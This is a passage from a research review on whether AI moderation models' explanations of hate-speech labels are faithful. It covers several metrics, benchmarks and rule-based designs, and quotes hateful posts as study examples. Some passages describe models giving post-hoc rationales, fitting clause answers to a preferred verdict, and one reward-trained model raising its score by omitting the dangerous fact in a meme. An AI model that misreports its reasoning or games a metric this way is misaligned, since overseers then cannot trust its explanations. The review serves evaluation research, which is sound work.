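The opposite premise, that every reason for a non-toxic label is necessary, has similar problems. It suits a list of absences such as "no slur", "no threat" and "no attack on a group", because omitting one leaves that possibility open. But Llama-70B also gave three reasons why a film summary was harmless, although its hero sets out to "kick as much Nazi ass as he can". The reasons were that the Nazis are the villains, that the phrase is an idiom, and that the tone fits an adventure film. The argument is still good without the third reason. Llama-70B requested another reason in only 1% to 9% of non-toxic cases, and some of the others probably didn't need one. Ministral-8B had the best necessity score, but only because it nearly always requested more reasons, whatever the label.

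Researchers could test the premise by having people judge whether each reason is enough under a stated policy, then counting how often the model agrees. Without these judgments, a low sufficiency score may mean either that the model reasons inconsistently or that it applies a different but defensible standard of proof.

### Quoted words and named groups

Another approach is to check whether an explanation contains the parts that a good one should have. Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, use four components, each scored from 0 to 1:

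- **Conclusion.** The explanation states whether the text is hateful. A program searches for phrases such as "text is hateful".
- **Quotation.** The explanation quotes part of the text, and hiding the quoted words changes the model's probability of "hateful".
- **Target group.** The explanation names a protected group. The program compares its words with a list from the United Nations, which users can replace with a platform's own list.
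- **Consistency.** The label, the quotation and the named group fit together. A "hateful" label, for instance, needs both an influential quotation and a target.

The final score is the average of the four. The second component, which Hu and Lee call "quotation faithfulness", requires running the model again as well as reading the explanation. For a "hateful" label, it is the size of the change in probability when the program hides the quoted words, much like the comprehensiveness measure for highlighted words. It shows whether the quoted words influenced the label, but not whether the rest of the explanation did. A model that quoted "white trash" would get the same quotation score whether it described the phrase as a racial slur or a complaint about litter. The score also ignores the direction of the change, so a quotation could score well even if hiding it made the text seem more hateful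 to the model.

For a "non-hateful" label, the quotation score is 1 minus the change. An explanation therefore scores well if it quotes words that make no difference, as is true of most words in a harmless post. This favours models that rarely find hate, even though HateXScore is meant to measure explanations separately from correct labels. When Hu and Lee put two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 50.4% and an F1 of 0.057 on HASOC, a set of social media posts. These figures imply that it recognised only about 24 of the 807 hateful posts. Yet it had the best HateXScore of the seven models, 0.933, for explaining why the posts were harmless.

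The published consistency rule for "non-hateful" labels is also odd. It requires a quotation score below 0.3 and no mention of a protected group. An explanation of why "I love immigrants" is harmless would fail because it has to mention immigrants. The program must have used a different rule from the one in the paper, because the reported results don't match it. On KOLD, a Korean dataset in which half of the 4,000 comments are non-hateful, GPT-4o's accuracy was 74.1%, so it must have labelled at least 964 comments non-hateful. Since 99.7% of its explanations named a group, nearly all of the explanations for those 964 comments should have failed, yet 98% of all its explanations passed.

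The program's scores agreed with human judgments about as well as the human annotators agreed with each other. Three annotators with moderation experience read 600 explanations by GPT-4o and decided whether each one quoted words that affected the label and named the right group. Hu and Lee measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which works like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters. Kappa was 0.758 for quotations and 0.731 for groups among the three annotators, and rose slightly to 0.783 and 0.746 with the program as a fourth rater.

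For named groups, this is good evidence that the program works. For quotations, the annotators could judge which words should matter, but not which ones had influenced GPT-4o. Their agreement with the program suggests that GPT-4o often reacts to the words people expect, but it can't confirm the reasons attached to those words.

HateXScore may be most useful for finding mistakes in datasets. When a model's label differed from the dataset's, annotators preferred the model's label in 74.8% of cases scoring above 0.5 and in 22.7% of the others. One such case was the post "hate white people.", which a dataset lists as non-hateful. However, as in GuardReasoner's relabelling test, the annotators had read the model's explanation first, which may have persuaded some of them.

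An explanation can also misread the post and still get a full score. One post reads "Calling white trash is an insult to styrofoam! The Klan is despicable." The post condemns the Ku Klux Klan, and the dataset labels it non-hateful. An explanation that called it hate speech against White people still scored 1.0, because it quoted an influential slur, named a group and stated a conclusion. When Hu and Lee replaced the quotation with "white bubble" or deleted the mention of the group, the score fell to 0.5. The program can detect missing parts, but not whether the explanation interprets the post correctly.

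### False claims about an image

An explanation is easier to check against the post when it makes factual claims, as explanations of memes usually do. Wang and colleagues, who describe the bleach meme, looked for factual errors in explanations of memes from four datasets: Harm-C on COVID-19, Harm-P on US politics, MAMI on misogyny and PrideMM on LGBTQ+ people. They compared several ways of producing the explanations, including methods that let a model zoom in on parts of the image.

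A language model divided each rationale into small factual claims, such as "a man is holding a bottle", and left out opinions. A second model with access to the image then marked each claim as supported or unsupported. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B used an ordinary chain of thought, 73% to 81% of its claims were supported, depending on the dataset. The rest were wrong or impossible to confirm. Errors were more common in claims about objects' properties and the relations between them than in claims about whether an object was present.

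More accurate labels didn't come with better-supported descriptions. On Harm-C, one method raised the labeling accuracy of the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B from 60.5% to 72.6%, while the share of supported claims in its descriptions fell from 69.1% to 59.1%. The zoom tools made no consistent difference. With one method, the 7B model used them on only 21% to 28% of memes in three of the datasets, and it often cropped so little that nearly the whole image remained.

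Wang and colleagues also tested whether rationales without visual errors reach the right conclusion from what they describe. They gave a judge model each rationale without the image, had it treat every visual claim as true, and used it to check for three mistakes: inventing harm in a harmless meme, explaining away harm in a harmful one, and attributing harm to the wrong target, category or point of view. The third mistake can occur even when the label is correct. On PrideMM, Qwen3-8B-VL misidentified the meme's attitude to the LGBTQ+ movement in about 45% of the memes it correctly labelled harmful.

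Their remedy is a form of reinforcement learning called TCG-RL. For each training meme, a fixed model first writes a rationale without tools, and a checker calculates the share of the rationale's claims that are supported. The model being trained then writes rationales with the tools. It gets a bonus if its share of supported claims is clearly higher than the fixed model's, and a penalty if it is clearly lower. It also gets rewards for the correct label, the right format and its own share of supported claims. The table shows the average percentage of supported claims in rationales by Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

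| Method | Harm-C | Harm-P | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, no extra training | 73.3 | 76.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 |
| TCG-RL without the comparison | 81.9 | 88.1 | 90.0 | 86.7 |
| TCG-RL | 94.5 | 97.0 | 97.8 | 95.8 |

Accuracy also rose on all four sets, by 6 to 17 points over the untrained model. The scores for drawing the right conclusion improved much less, by 2 points or fewer on Harm-C and Harm-P.

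The gain in supported claims is probably smaller than it looks, because training rewarded the same kind of score used in the test. A model can raise that score by looking more carefully or by making fewer risky claims. Both happened with the bleach meme. A model trained with an earlier method, Thyme, mistook the bottle for "cough drops" and labelled the meme harmless. The model trained with TCG-RL read the captions and correctly labelled the meme harmful, but its rationale mentioned only "a political figure and a product". It avoided a mistake about the bleach by leaving it out, although the bleach is what makes the meme dangerous. A fairer score would also count the important facts that a rationale omits.

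A rationale can also describe the image wrongly and still be faithful. If Thyme's model mistook the bleach for cough drops, that mistake may be why it labelled the meme harmless, in which case its false rationale would be faithful. A developer who wants to fix the model would learn more from that rationale than from a correct description that had no effect on the label.

### Policy rules quoted after the label

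A rationale that quotes a rule is even easier to check, because a program can search the policy for the exact words. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, collected such quotations from models that had just labelled posts from Bluesky. The researchers had labelled 4,000 posts themselves as a reference, and they studied the quotations for 1,000 posts that Bluesky had moderated. The prompt contained 177 rules across the label definitions, Bluesky's community guidelines and detailed instructions.

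The model first gave its label. It then received a second prompt for an explanation of two or three sentences and "exact verbatim excerpts" from the policy, with instructions to leave out its reasoning process and any alternatives it had considered. The explanations are therefore post-hoc rationales by design. The two models in the main comparison, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, can reason before they answer, but the analysis covers only the justifications they wrote afterwards.

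Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of the policy's rules, and Qwen3.5 never cited 47.5%. When the two models chose the same label, they cited the rules with similar frequency (a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical order). When they chose different labels, the correlation fell to 0.58. Majumdar and colleagues see this as a sign that the models disagree because they interpret the policy differently.

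The label alone could produce the same pattern. A model that has labelled a post "rude" will tend to quote the definition of "rude", and one that has labelled it safe will tend to quote an exception. For example, one post says "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma 4 called it a threat and quoted the ban on inciting violence, while Qwen3.5 called it safe and quoted the rule that allows vigorous debate and political criticism. Each quotation supports the model's label, regardless of why the model chose that label.

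Two of the researchers judged which model had the better label in such disagreements, and which had quoted better support for its label. They agreed only slightly more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.27 for labels and 0.25 for quotations. A long policy often contains support for either label in a borderline case, so a relevant quotation doesn't show which label is right.

An exact quotation shows that the rule exists. It also gives a user who appeals something definite to dispute, such as whether a joke about punching Nazis incites violence. Majumdar and colleagues don't report how often the quotations were exact. Their published examples word the anti-discrimination rule in more than one way, though they may have shortened the quotations for print. A service that shows quotations to users could check each one automatically and reject any that don't match the policy.

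To test whether a quoted rule affected the label, one could delete it from the policy and run the model again, then do the same with a rule of similar length that the model didn't quote. Majumdar and colleagues made a broader comparison by leaving out the community guidelines, the detailed instructions or both. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, 95% of Gemma 4's decisions to flag or not flag a post stayed the same throughout, as did 96% of Qwen3.5's. Most of these posts were plainly harmless, so the models could usually classify them without detailed rules. Still, the detailed instructions cut the share of posts that the models flagged by roughly half. But if a model makes the same decision without the guidelines, the guideline it quotes wasn't necessary for that decision.

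## Is agreement with human experts evidence of sound reasoning?

A rationale can be consistent and quote a real rule but still interpret a post in a way that no experienced moderator would accept, so researchers also compare models' reasons with those people give for the same posts. A close match shows that a rationale is plausible. To treat the match as evidence of sound reasoning, researchers also need to know how the people arrived at their reasons and how the model came to match them.

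### Highlighted words

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first hate speech benchmark with human highlights. It contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and the majority decided the label. If that label was hate speech or offensive, two or three people then highlighted the words that justified it, usually five or six words in a post of about 23.

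To measure the overlap between two highlights, researchers divide the number of words that appear in both by the number that appear in at least one. Suppose a person highlights "confusing" and "liberals" in "Stop confusing liberals with facts", and a model highlights "liberals" and "facts". They share one word out of three, so the overlap is 0.33. HateXplain counts an overlap above 0.5 as a match and combines the matches into an F1 score.

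The table lists this score alongside accuracy and the two deletion measures, comprehensiveness (higher is better) and sufficiency (lower is better). In each row, the model's highlights are the words with the largest attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes when the model combines the words.

| Model | Trained on human highlights | Accuracy | Match with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
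|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN | Yes | 62.9% | 0.222 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| BERT | No | 69.0% | 0.130 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT | Yes | 69.8% | 0.120 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT with SRA | Yes | 69.6% | 0.539 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

The first three rows are from Mathew and colleagues' study. Their most accurate model, a version of BERT, matched people's highlights less often than BiRNN, an older and weaker design. They concluded that accuracy alone isn't enough to choose a model.

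The last row is from *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025). The paper's method, SRA, penalises a model during training when its attention weights differ from the human highlights. The match between weights and highlights rose more than fourfold, but comprehensiveness stayed about the same, so deleting the highlighted words lowered the model's confidence about as much as before. Sufficiency improved, meaning the highlighted words alone were now enough for the label.

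A model can learn to produce human-looking highlights without relying on them. SRA trains only one of BERT's 144 attention heads (the components that compute attention weights) to match human highlights, and the other 143 can still pass on information about any word in the post. When Eilertsen and colleagues varied the strength of this training, the match rose from 0.019 to 0.572, while the F1 score for the labels hardly changed.

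### Whose reasons are the standard?

People who agree on a label often highlight different words as the reason for it. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement scores for HateXplain, which was annotated by crowdworkers, of 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for highlights, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two experts who annotated a Portuguese dataset agreed more on both, but less on highlights (0.62) than on labels (0.75).

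Researchers usually keep only the words that most annotators highlighted, which can produce a highlight that nobody chose. For example, if one annotator highlights "confusing liberals", another highlights "liberals" and "facts", and a third highlights "confusing" and "facts", the majority version contains all three words because two annotators chose each one.

People can also highlight the same words and choose different labels. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found that annotators disagreed about the label on 48.7% of HateXplain's training posts. They also examined test posts on which annotators were split between "hate speech" and "offensive". In 58.2% of the pairs of annotators who had chosen different labels, the highlights overlapped by more than half, and some were identical. The researchers think this suggests that the annotators considered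 the same evidence but drew the line between the two labels in different places.

Matching the human highlights is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than it seems. Mathew and colleagues asked annotators to highlight words that justified the final label, so a person who had voted "offensive" may have been highlighting support for "hate speech". They also note that they couldn't always get the original annotator to do the highlighting. Even without these problems, a highlight doesn't show how the annotator distinguishes offensive language from hate speech, so a model could reproduce it exactly and still apply a different standard.

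Training and a structured form don't remove the disagreement. When annotators filled in Schouten and colleagues' toxic reasoning forms, their agreement averaged 0.42 on whether a comment might be toxic, and between 0.03 and 0.36 on the features of the implied message. The experts who annotated the English and Dutch comments did not agree with each other consistently more than the students who annotated the other four languages.

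However, a low agreement score can overstate how much people disagree. The annotators reviewed their differences on 47 English comments. Their original answers were identical in 34% to 82% of cases, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and counted different but equally correct answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. A model whose reason differs from the expert's may therefore have given another good reason.

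*Agreement Is Not Alignment* compares people's and models' labels and reasons for moral judgments rather than moderation. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge 500 short cases. Three leading models of the time matched the majority's label in 88% to 89% of cases. People and models explained why an everyday action was wrong by picking from a list of ten principles, such as harm, honesty and respect. The overlap in their choices averaged 0.35 between a person and a model, 0.42 between two people, and 0.69 between two of the leading models.

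The gap between 0.35 and 0.42 is modest. Much of the difference between people's and models' justifications for the same labels, which Machidon and colleagues stress, is ordinary disagreement among people. The models' agreement with one another is more striking. A developer who asked several models for their reasons could mistake that agreement for a general consensus, even though people don't share it.

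*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found a similar asymmetry in language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators' agreement on the type of reasoning was a better predictor of their agreement on the label than the reverse. A model's agreement with experts on the label is therefore weak evidence that it agrees with their reasons.

### Written statements of what a post implies

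Highlights can't express an unstated insult, so ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues asked for written statements instead in *Latent Hatred* (2021). For each of 6,346 implicitly hateful tweets, two annotators named the target and completed a short sentence about it. Yang and colleagues later found these notes too brief to help much in training.

For the tweet "white revolution is the only solution", one human annotator wrote "white people are superior to other races". GPT-2, an early language model that ElSherief and colleagues trained on such statements, wrote "non-white people are inferior". Most readers would accept either statement, but GPT-2's gets a low score on the main metric, BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases. On average, GPT-2's statements scored 58.9 against both human versions and 75.3 against the closer one, which shows how much the score depended on which annotator's wording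 was used as the standard.

Huang, Kwak and An (2023), in *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, compared these statements with explanations by the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI has since replaced. For each of 795 tweets from the dataset, they asked ChatGPT three times whether the tweet was implicitly hateful and why. Overall, ChatGPT labelled 636 of them (80%) hateful. Every tweet in the test already had a hateful label, so the test could not measure how often ChatGPT wrongly labels tweets hateful.

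Crowdworkers rated the explanations for 100 of the tweets on a scale from 1 to 7. ChatGPT's explanations averaged 5.39 for clarity and the human-written ones averaged 4.68, with no significant difference in how informative they were. The gap in clarity may come partly from the format, because ChatGPT wrote full explanations while the human annotators had written only conclusions, such as "non-white people are enemies", without describing how the tweet implied them.

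That conclusion was about a tweet asking whether "identitarianism", a white nationalist ideology, had a better future than the "alt right label". ChatGPT said once that it was unclear whether the tweet was hateful, once that it was hateful, and once that it was not, and gave a sensible reason each time.

Huang and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate the 159 tweets that ChatGPT had not labelled hateful, from −1 (not hateful) to 1 (hateful). The average rating was −0.41 for the tweet alone, −0.52 with ChatGPT's explanation, and 0.29 with the human statement. People's ratings depended heavily on which explanation they read, so their agreement with an explanation can't establish that it is right.

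### Seven steps in Persian

A newer benchmark covers more of the path from post to verdict. Kalhor, Kamandloo and colleagues (2026), in *From Triage to Impact*, divide the analysis of a Persian post into seven steps. For the comment about liberals, the answers might be:

1. Offensive language.
2. Liberals, for their political affiliation.
3. Harmful stereotyping.
4. Degradation, one of four kinds of moral offence.
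5. The words "confusing liberals with facts".
6. Liberals cannot handle facts.
7. Low severity, with a sentence on possible consequences.

Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, wrote these answers for all 1,200 posts in the benchmark. Two native speakers then annotated 100 of the posts without seeing Gemini's answers or each other's. They were computer engineering undergraduates with basic training in language processing, so their annotations are not an expert standard. The paper's first author settled their disagreements.

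The table shows how well the students agreed with each other, how well Gemini agreed with the settled answers, and how well eight other models, including Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.2, agreed with Gemini. Scores are F1 percentages unless otherwise noted.

| Step | Two students | Gemini and settled answers | Eight models and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Category | Kappa 0.743 | 88.8 | 48.0–82.8 |
| 2. Group attacked | 82.0 | 94.0 | 42.7–71.1 |
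| 2. Aspect of identity attacked | 66.3 | 88.2 | 45.0–73.4 |
| 3. Tactic | 74.9 | 90.1 | 60.5–85.8 |
| 4. Moral offence | 77.2 | 92.0 | 61.1–78.3 |
| 5. Words showing the tactic (overlap, %) | 80.3 | 84.3 | 46.4–75.0 |
| 6. Implied message (similarity in meaning, %) | 58.8 | 64.9 | 60.3–74.5 |
| 7. Severity (weighted kappa) | 0.822 | 0.955 | 0.525–0.829 |

The students chose the same category for 81% of posts (kappa 0.743). They agreed less about the tactic and the aspect of identity under attack. They chose the same severity level in only 61.8% of cases, but weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, such as "high" and "severe".

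Even if two people usually agree on each step, they may agree on every step for only a small share of posts. If they agreed 80% of the time on each of seven independent steps, they would agree on all seven for only 21% of posts (0.8⁷). Real answers aren't independent, so the true figure may well be higher, but a full human trace is still one of several that competent people could write.

The benchmark can also show whether the first six steps help models with the last one, rating severity. All eight models' ratings agreed better with Gemini's, measured by weighted kappa, when the models worked through those steps first. DeepSeek V3 improved from 0.336 to 0.736. Five models improved and three got worse on F1, which gives no credit for near misses. Gemini had gone through the same steps to produce the reference ratings, so some of the improvement may come from following its procedure rather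 than from judging severity better.

### When a model drafts the standard

The students' answers are a fairly independent check because the students never saw Gemini's answers. But Kalhor and colleagues used the students' answers only to decide whether Gemini was reliable enough, and then made Gemini's answers the reference for the benchmark. The eight models' scores therefore measure agreement with another language model.

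This matters most for the implied message. All eight models' versions were closer in meaning to Gemini's than the two students' versions were to each other. Grok's versions scored 74.5% for similarity to Gemini's, while Gemini's scored 64.9% against the settled human versions. The human comparisons cover fewer posts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, language models tend to phrase such statements alike, so a high score may partly reflect writing like a language model.

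At every step, Gemini agreed with the settled answers more than the students agreed with each other. This may be because the settled answers contained fewer mistakes. Two people who each make independent mistakes on 10% of yes-or-no questions will agree on only 82% of them. Once someone corrects their disagreements, nearly all the answers are right, and an accurate model will match them more often than the two people matched each other. Gemini's agreement could also be higher because the first author knew its answers when settling disagreements. Kalhor and colleagues specify that the students worked without Gemini's answers, but not that the first author did.

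People who review a model's draft are less independent than these students. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) had 410 annotators label texts on subjective questions, and showed some of them a model's suggestions. Those annotators often adopted the suggestions, which made them more confident but no faster. When the researchers scored the model against the resulting labels, its F1 for some labels was up to 0.56 higher than when they scored it against labels from people who saw no suggestions.

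Reviewers of written reasons probably face the same problem, since it is easier to approve a fluent explanation than to think of a different one. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), the standard explanations of hateful and propagandistic memes came from GPT-4o. Human reviewers gave them about 4 out of 5 for qualities such as clarity, plausibility and faithfulness. Those ratings suggest that the explanations are readable and sensible, but they can't establish faithfulness or show what the reviewers would have written themselves.

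### Similar effort on hard cases

Researchers can compare how much effort people and models put into a decision, instead of comparing the reasons they give. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) had 1,854 US adults each compare 15 pairs of invented social media posts and choose the post in each pair that was more likely to break a hate speech policy like X's. The posts varied in slurs, swearing, topic, likes, replies, and the author's apparent race and gender. Six reasoning models received the same pairs. To measure effort, Davidson recorded the time until each person's first click and the number of tokens in each model's chain of thought.

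People took longest, and models produced the longest chains of thought, on pairs of posts with the same or similarly offensive slurs. When the slurs were identical, people took about 31% longer, and the models' chains of thought were 51% to 306% longer. The correlation between response time and reasoning length was weak for single decisions, at 0.15 to 0.19, but was 0.85 to 0.93 after Davidson averaged the results for each combination of slurs. Averaging removes differences unrelated to the posts, such as how fast a person reads. Reasoning length could therefore help a service identify the kinds of posts that people find hard, but it is much less informative about a single post.

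Three raters also examined 200 summaries of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning. When the slurs were identical, 95% of the summaries mentioned the topic, compared with 78% when the slurs differed. The summaries also mentioned likes and replies more often when the slurs were identical. In one case, Gemini called a post's 26 likes "a red flag", compared with 2 likes for the other post.

People and models can both take longer to choose between the same two posts without reasoning alike. If one post has a much worse slur, anyone can choose it at a glance. If the slurs are the same, it takes longer to find another difference. A person might then decide by topic and a model by the number of likes. Both will need more time, but they may choose different posts.

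People and models agreed least on the pairs that tended to take both the most effort. On the fifth of pairs where a model reasoned longest, it chose the same post as the person only 51% to 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. On the fifth where it reasoned least, they agreed 75% to 95% of the time. Only one person judged each pair, so two people might have disagreed just as often on the hard ones.

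Davidson claims only that effort rises with difficulty in both, and accepts that the factors in Gemini's summaries may be post-hoc rationalisations. The number of likes was random, so the design would allow a further test. If the summaries are faithful, likes should affect Gemini's choice more when the summary mentions them than when it doesn't.

### Finding a missing step

The best argument for expert-written traces is that they help locate mistakes. A label shows only that a model got a post wrong. If an expert explains that "let's donate a boat for them to go home" is an insincere offer, and the model's trace describes it as kind, a developer knows which premise to examine. The Persian benchmark allows this kind of diagnosis across many posts. All eight models missed at least 39% of attacks on human rights activists, journalists and academics, a weakness that a single score for harmful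 content would hide.

An expert's trace can expose a bad argument for a correct label. For example, a model may correctly label the boat comment hateful but explain that it mocks poor sailors. Whether or not that explanation reflects how the model chose the label, a moderator shouldn't send it to the user, and a developer should expect similar mistakes elsewhere.

But the human explanations may also be reconstructions. The highlights in HateXplain and the statements in Latent Hatred came after the label, and Chen and Wang's annotators knew that a comment was toxic before they wrote out the steps to its meaning. Someone familiar with the slang may recognise an insult at once and work out six steps only when asked to explain. A model that skips those steps isn't necessarily reasoning worse than the expert did. Researchers could reduce the problem by having experts write down their interpretation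 before they choose a label.

Agreement with experts is also weaker evidence if the model was trained on similar explanations. Such a model will write explanations that resemble the experts' whether or not it uses them to choose the label. Many newer models may have been trained on public datasets such as HateXplain.

If the model left out a step that the expert included, a developer can test whether the omission caused a mistake by adding the expert's premise to the model's chain of thought and letting the model continue. The premise should not state the verdict, and the test needs the same control with harmless posts as Su and colleagues' premise experiment. If the model still labels the boat comment "non-toxic" after being told that the offer is insincere, the missing premise was not the only cause of the mistake.

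## Can a system be built so that its stated reasons determine the label?

A system can be designed so that its label depends only on its stated reasons. Researchers call such a system faithful by construction. A simple version asks a model two questions about a comment, records the answers, and labels the comment hateful only if both are "yes". With an ordinary chain of thought, a developer can test whether the reasoning affects the label by adding an expert's premise, one post at a time. This system needs no such test, because a line of code computes the label from the answers. But the design does not explain why the model answered the questions as it did.

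### Labels from extracted words

FRESH, a method that Jain and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses extracted words as the stated reasons. One model picks words from a text, and a separate model chooses the label from those words alone, so it can't take their context into account. If the first model picks "confusing liberals" from both "Stop confusing liberals with facts" and "This tax form is confusing liberals and conservatives alike", the second model has to give both comments the same label.

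Nirmal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to hate speech in *Towards Interpretable Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Model-extracted Rationales*. In their system, SHIELD, GPT-3.5 lists the phrases, derogatory terms and swear words that promote hatred in a post. One model turns this list into an embedding. HateBERT, a version of BERT trained on abusive Reddit posts, turns the full post into a second embedding. SHIELD joins the two, and a small network computes the label from them.

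The network therefore receives information about the full post, so the label isn't based only on the extracted words. Training could even produce a network that makes no use of them. Nirmal and colleagues kept the full post because its context may matter, but they still describe SHIELD as faithful by construction, which is true of FRESH but not of SHIELD.

SHIELD's accuracy was within one percentage point of HateBERT's on four of five datasets. A network that ignored the word list would have produced the same result, though Nirmal and colleagues find it encouraging because interpretable models often lose accuracy. On the fifth dataset, of Twitter posts, accuracy rose from 56% to 64%, so the words may have helped, but the gain disappeared when the researchers used a different model to embed the list. A direct test would be to give SHIELD the word list from another post and count how many labels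 change.

Even a strict version of SHIELD would not explain why GPT-3.5 chose the words it extracted. GPT-3.5 is prompted to respond with "non-hateful" if it finds nothing to list, so it may in effect label the post itself. GPT-3.5 extracted only the name of the group from a Twitter post that began "show me the black muslims". If a second model labelled the post from those words alone, a moderator would know that the group's name determined the label, but not why GPT-3.5 treated the name as hateful.

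### A fixed rule for separate answers

In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) split the definitions of hate speech in four datasets into separate questions and combined the answers with fixed rules. For HateCheck, the model has to decide whether a text targets a protected group, or a member because of their membership, and whether it is abusive:

hate = targeting AND abuse

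Dynamic, a set of texts that people wrote to fool classifiers, needs a longer rule because its definition also covers praise for hateful organisations:

hate = intent AND (support OR (protected target AND hostile conduct))

The researchers compared these rules with asking the same model directly whether the text was hateful. They tested ten models, including Jev and Laya, which return choices instead of generated text, and two commercial language models with reasoning turned off. The table shows some results as macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts. MHS is a set of comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter.

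| Model | Dataset | Direct question | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | MHS | 0.220 | 0.578 |
| Laya | MHS | 0.695 | 0.732 |
| Laya | Dynamic | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| Jev | Dynamic | 0.826 | 0.843 |
| Decider | HateCheck | 0.730 | 0.390 |
| GPT-6 Sol | HateXplain | 0.776 | 0.720 |
| GPT-6 Sol | HateCheck | 0.976 | 0.978 |

On Dynamic, MHS and HateXplain, separate questions significantly improved 6 of 30 scores and lowered 11. On HateCheck, they improved none of 10 and lowered 3.

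An AND rule clears more harmless posts but also misses more hateful ones. If a model answers each of two questions correctly for 90% of hateful posts, and its errors are independent, the rule catches 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them. Qwen3.5-2B benefited from the rule because it had called almost every MHS comment hateful when asked directly. The rule corrected 1,255 of these false positives, and in 96% of those the model had found abuse but no attack on an identity. But Decider's recall on HateCheck fell from 0.76 to 0.17.

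A developer can also make a model flag fewer posts by raising its threshold, the score at which it labels a post hateful. Paschalides and colleagues tried this with three models, choosing each threshold with at most a few hundred labelled texts. In nine comparisons, separate questions did significantly better than the adjusted threshold once and significantly worse three times. Splitting the decision therefore rarely improved accuracy more than adjusting the threshold did. Its main benefit is that it records which answers determined the label.

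That record can be accurate and still leave out a bias. In Wang and Song's identity swaps, Hy4 treated "I really can't stand women like you" as a personal remark but the same sentence about trans people as hateful. If Hy4 had answered separate questions, it might have answered "no" to the targeting question for women and "yes" for trans people. The record would correctly show that these answers determined the labels, but not that the identity word determined the answers. To detect that, researchers would have to run the identity swap on the targeting question.

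A model can also choose its answers to fit a verdict. In this experiment, the prompt for the separate questions included the rule, and the commercial models gave all their answers in one response. A model inclined to call a text hateful could therefore answer "yes" to everything. This doesn't always happen, since Qwen3.5-2B's answers often contradicted its own direct label. Withholding the rule would make it harder for a model to fit its answers to a verdict.

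### One wrong answer in a written policy

Longer policies need longer formulas. Oh, Stern and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, present Logitext, a language for marking up a policy so that a language model judges each clause and a logic program combines the judgements. One policy defines disruptive behaviour, d, as:

d = C₁ AND C₂ AND (C₃ OR C₄ OR C₅)

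The table applies the formula to "Stop confusing liberals with facts". The model's answers are invented and include one mistake.

| Clause | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| C₁: The message addresses a group. | True | True |
| C₂: Ethnicity, gender, colour, nationality, sexual orientation, race or physical disability defines the group. | False | True |
| C₃: The message contains bias, such as stereotyping. | True | True |
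| C₄: The message relates to violence. | False | False |
| C₅: The message relates to genocide. | False | False |

With the correct answers, d is false, because the formula requires C₂ to be true and it is false. With the model's answers, d is true and the service removes the comment. To find the mistake, a reviewer can reverse one answer at a time. Reversing C₁, C₂ or C₃ changes the label, while reversing C₄ or C₅ doesn't, so the reviewer has three answers to check. The model's answer to C₂ is wrong because the policy's list doesn't include political beliefs. If C₄ had been the only mistake, the comment would have stayed up.

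The reviewer now knows which answer to correct but not why the model gave it. The model may have missed the list, or it may have classified the comment as insulting and then answered "true" to everything that would justify removal. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) makes the same distinction for rules that classify chatbot responses. Its rule for a justified refusal can be applied correctly to the recorded attributes of a conversation even if the language model got an attribute wrong, so checking the rule and checking the attributes are separate tasks. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of moderation on images with text, likewise separates matching a case to individual rules from combining those rules.

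Oh and colleagues examined such mistakes by running messages through a fuller version of this policy 100 times each with GPT-4.1 nano. The model was usually either always right or always wrong on a given clause, so repeating the question would rarely expose an error. Most messages had at least one wrong answer, often about gender. They point out that a wrong "true" on gender does no harm if gender is one of several alternatives joined by OR. This holds when another alternative is also true, as in an attack on an ethnic group, or when the rest of the formula is false. In the comment about liberals, every alternative in C₂ should be false, so a wrong answer on gender alone would reverse the label. Even in the attack on an ethnic group, a notice that cited gender would give the user a false reason for a correct removal.

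The moderation benchmark used to test Logitext has five policies, on drugs, politics, religion, bullying and fraud, with 6 to 22 clauses each. GPT-4o labelled messages more accurately with Logitext than with an ordinary prompt, but each policy had only 12 messages, so one message changes a policy's accuracy by about 8 percentage points. On 50 examples from a separate abuse-detection task, Logitext was right 63% of the time and an ordinary prompt 75%. Sometimes the model misjudged a clause even though it labelled the text correctly when it considered the whole policy. Other errors came from people's markup, such as treating a list of examples as a list of requirements.

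*Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) uses Claude Opus 4.7 to translate each policy into a logic program once. For each new case, a smaller model fills in a list of facts, and a solver, a program that works out what follows from logical statements, makes the decision. The smaller model never receives the full policy, so it has less room to fit the facts to a verdict. The logic helps most when the facts are easy to establish.

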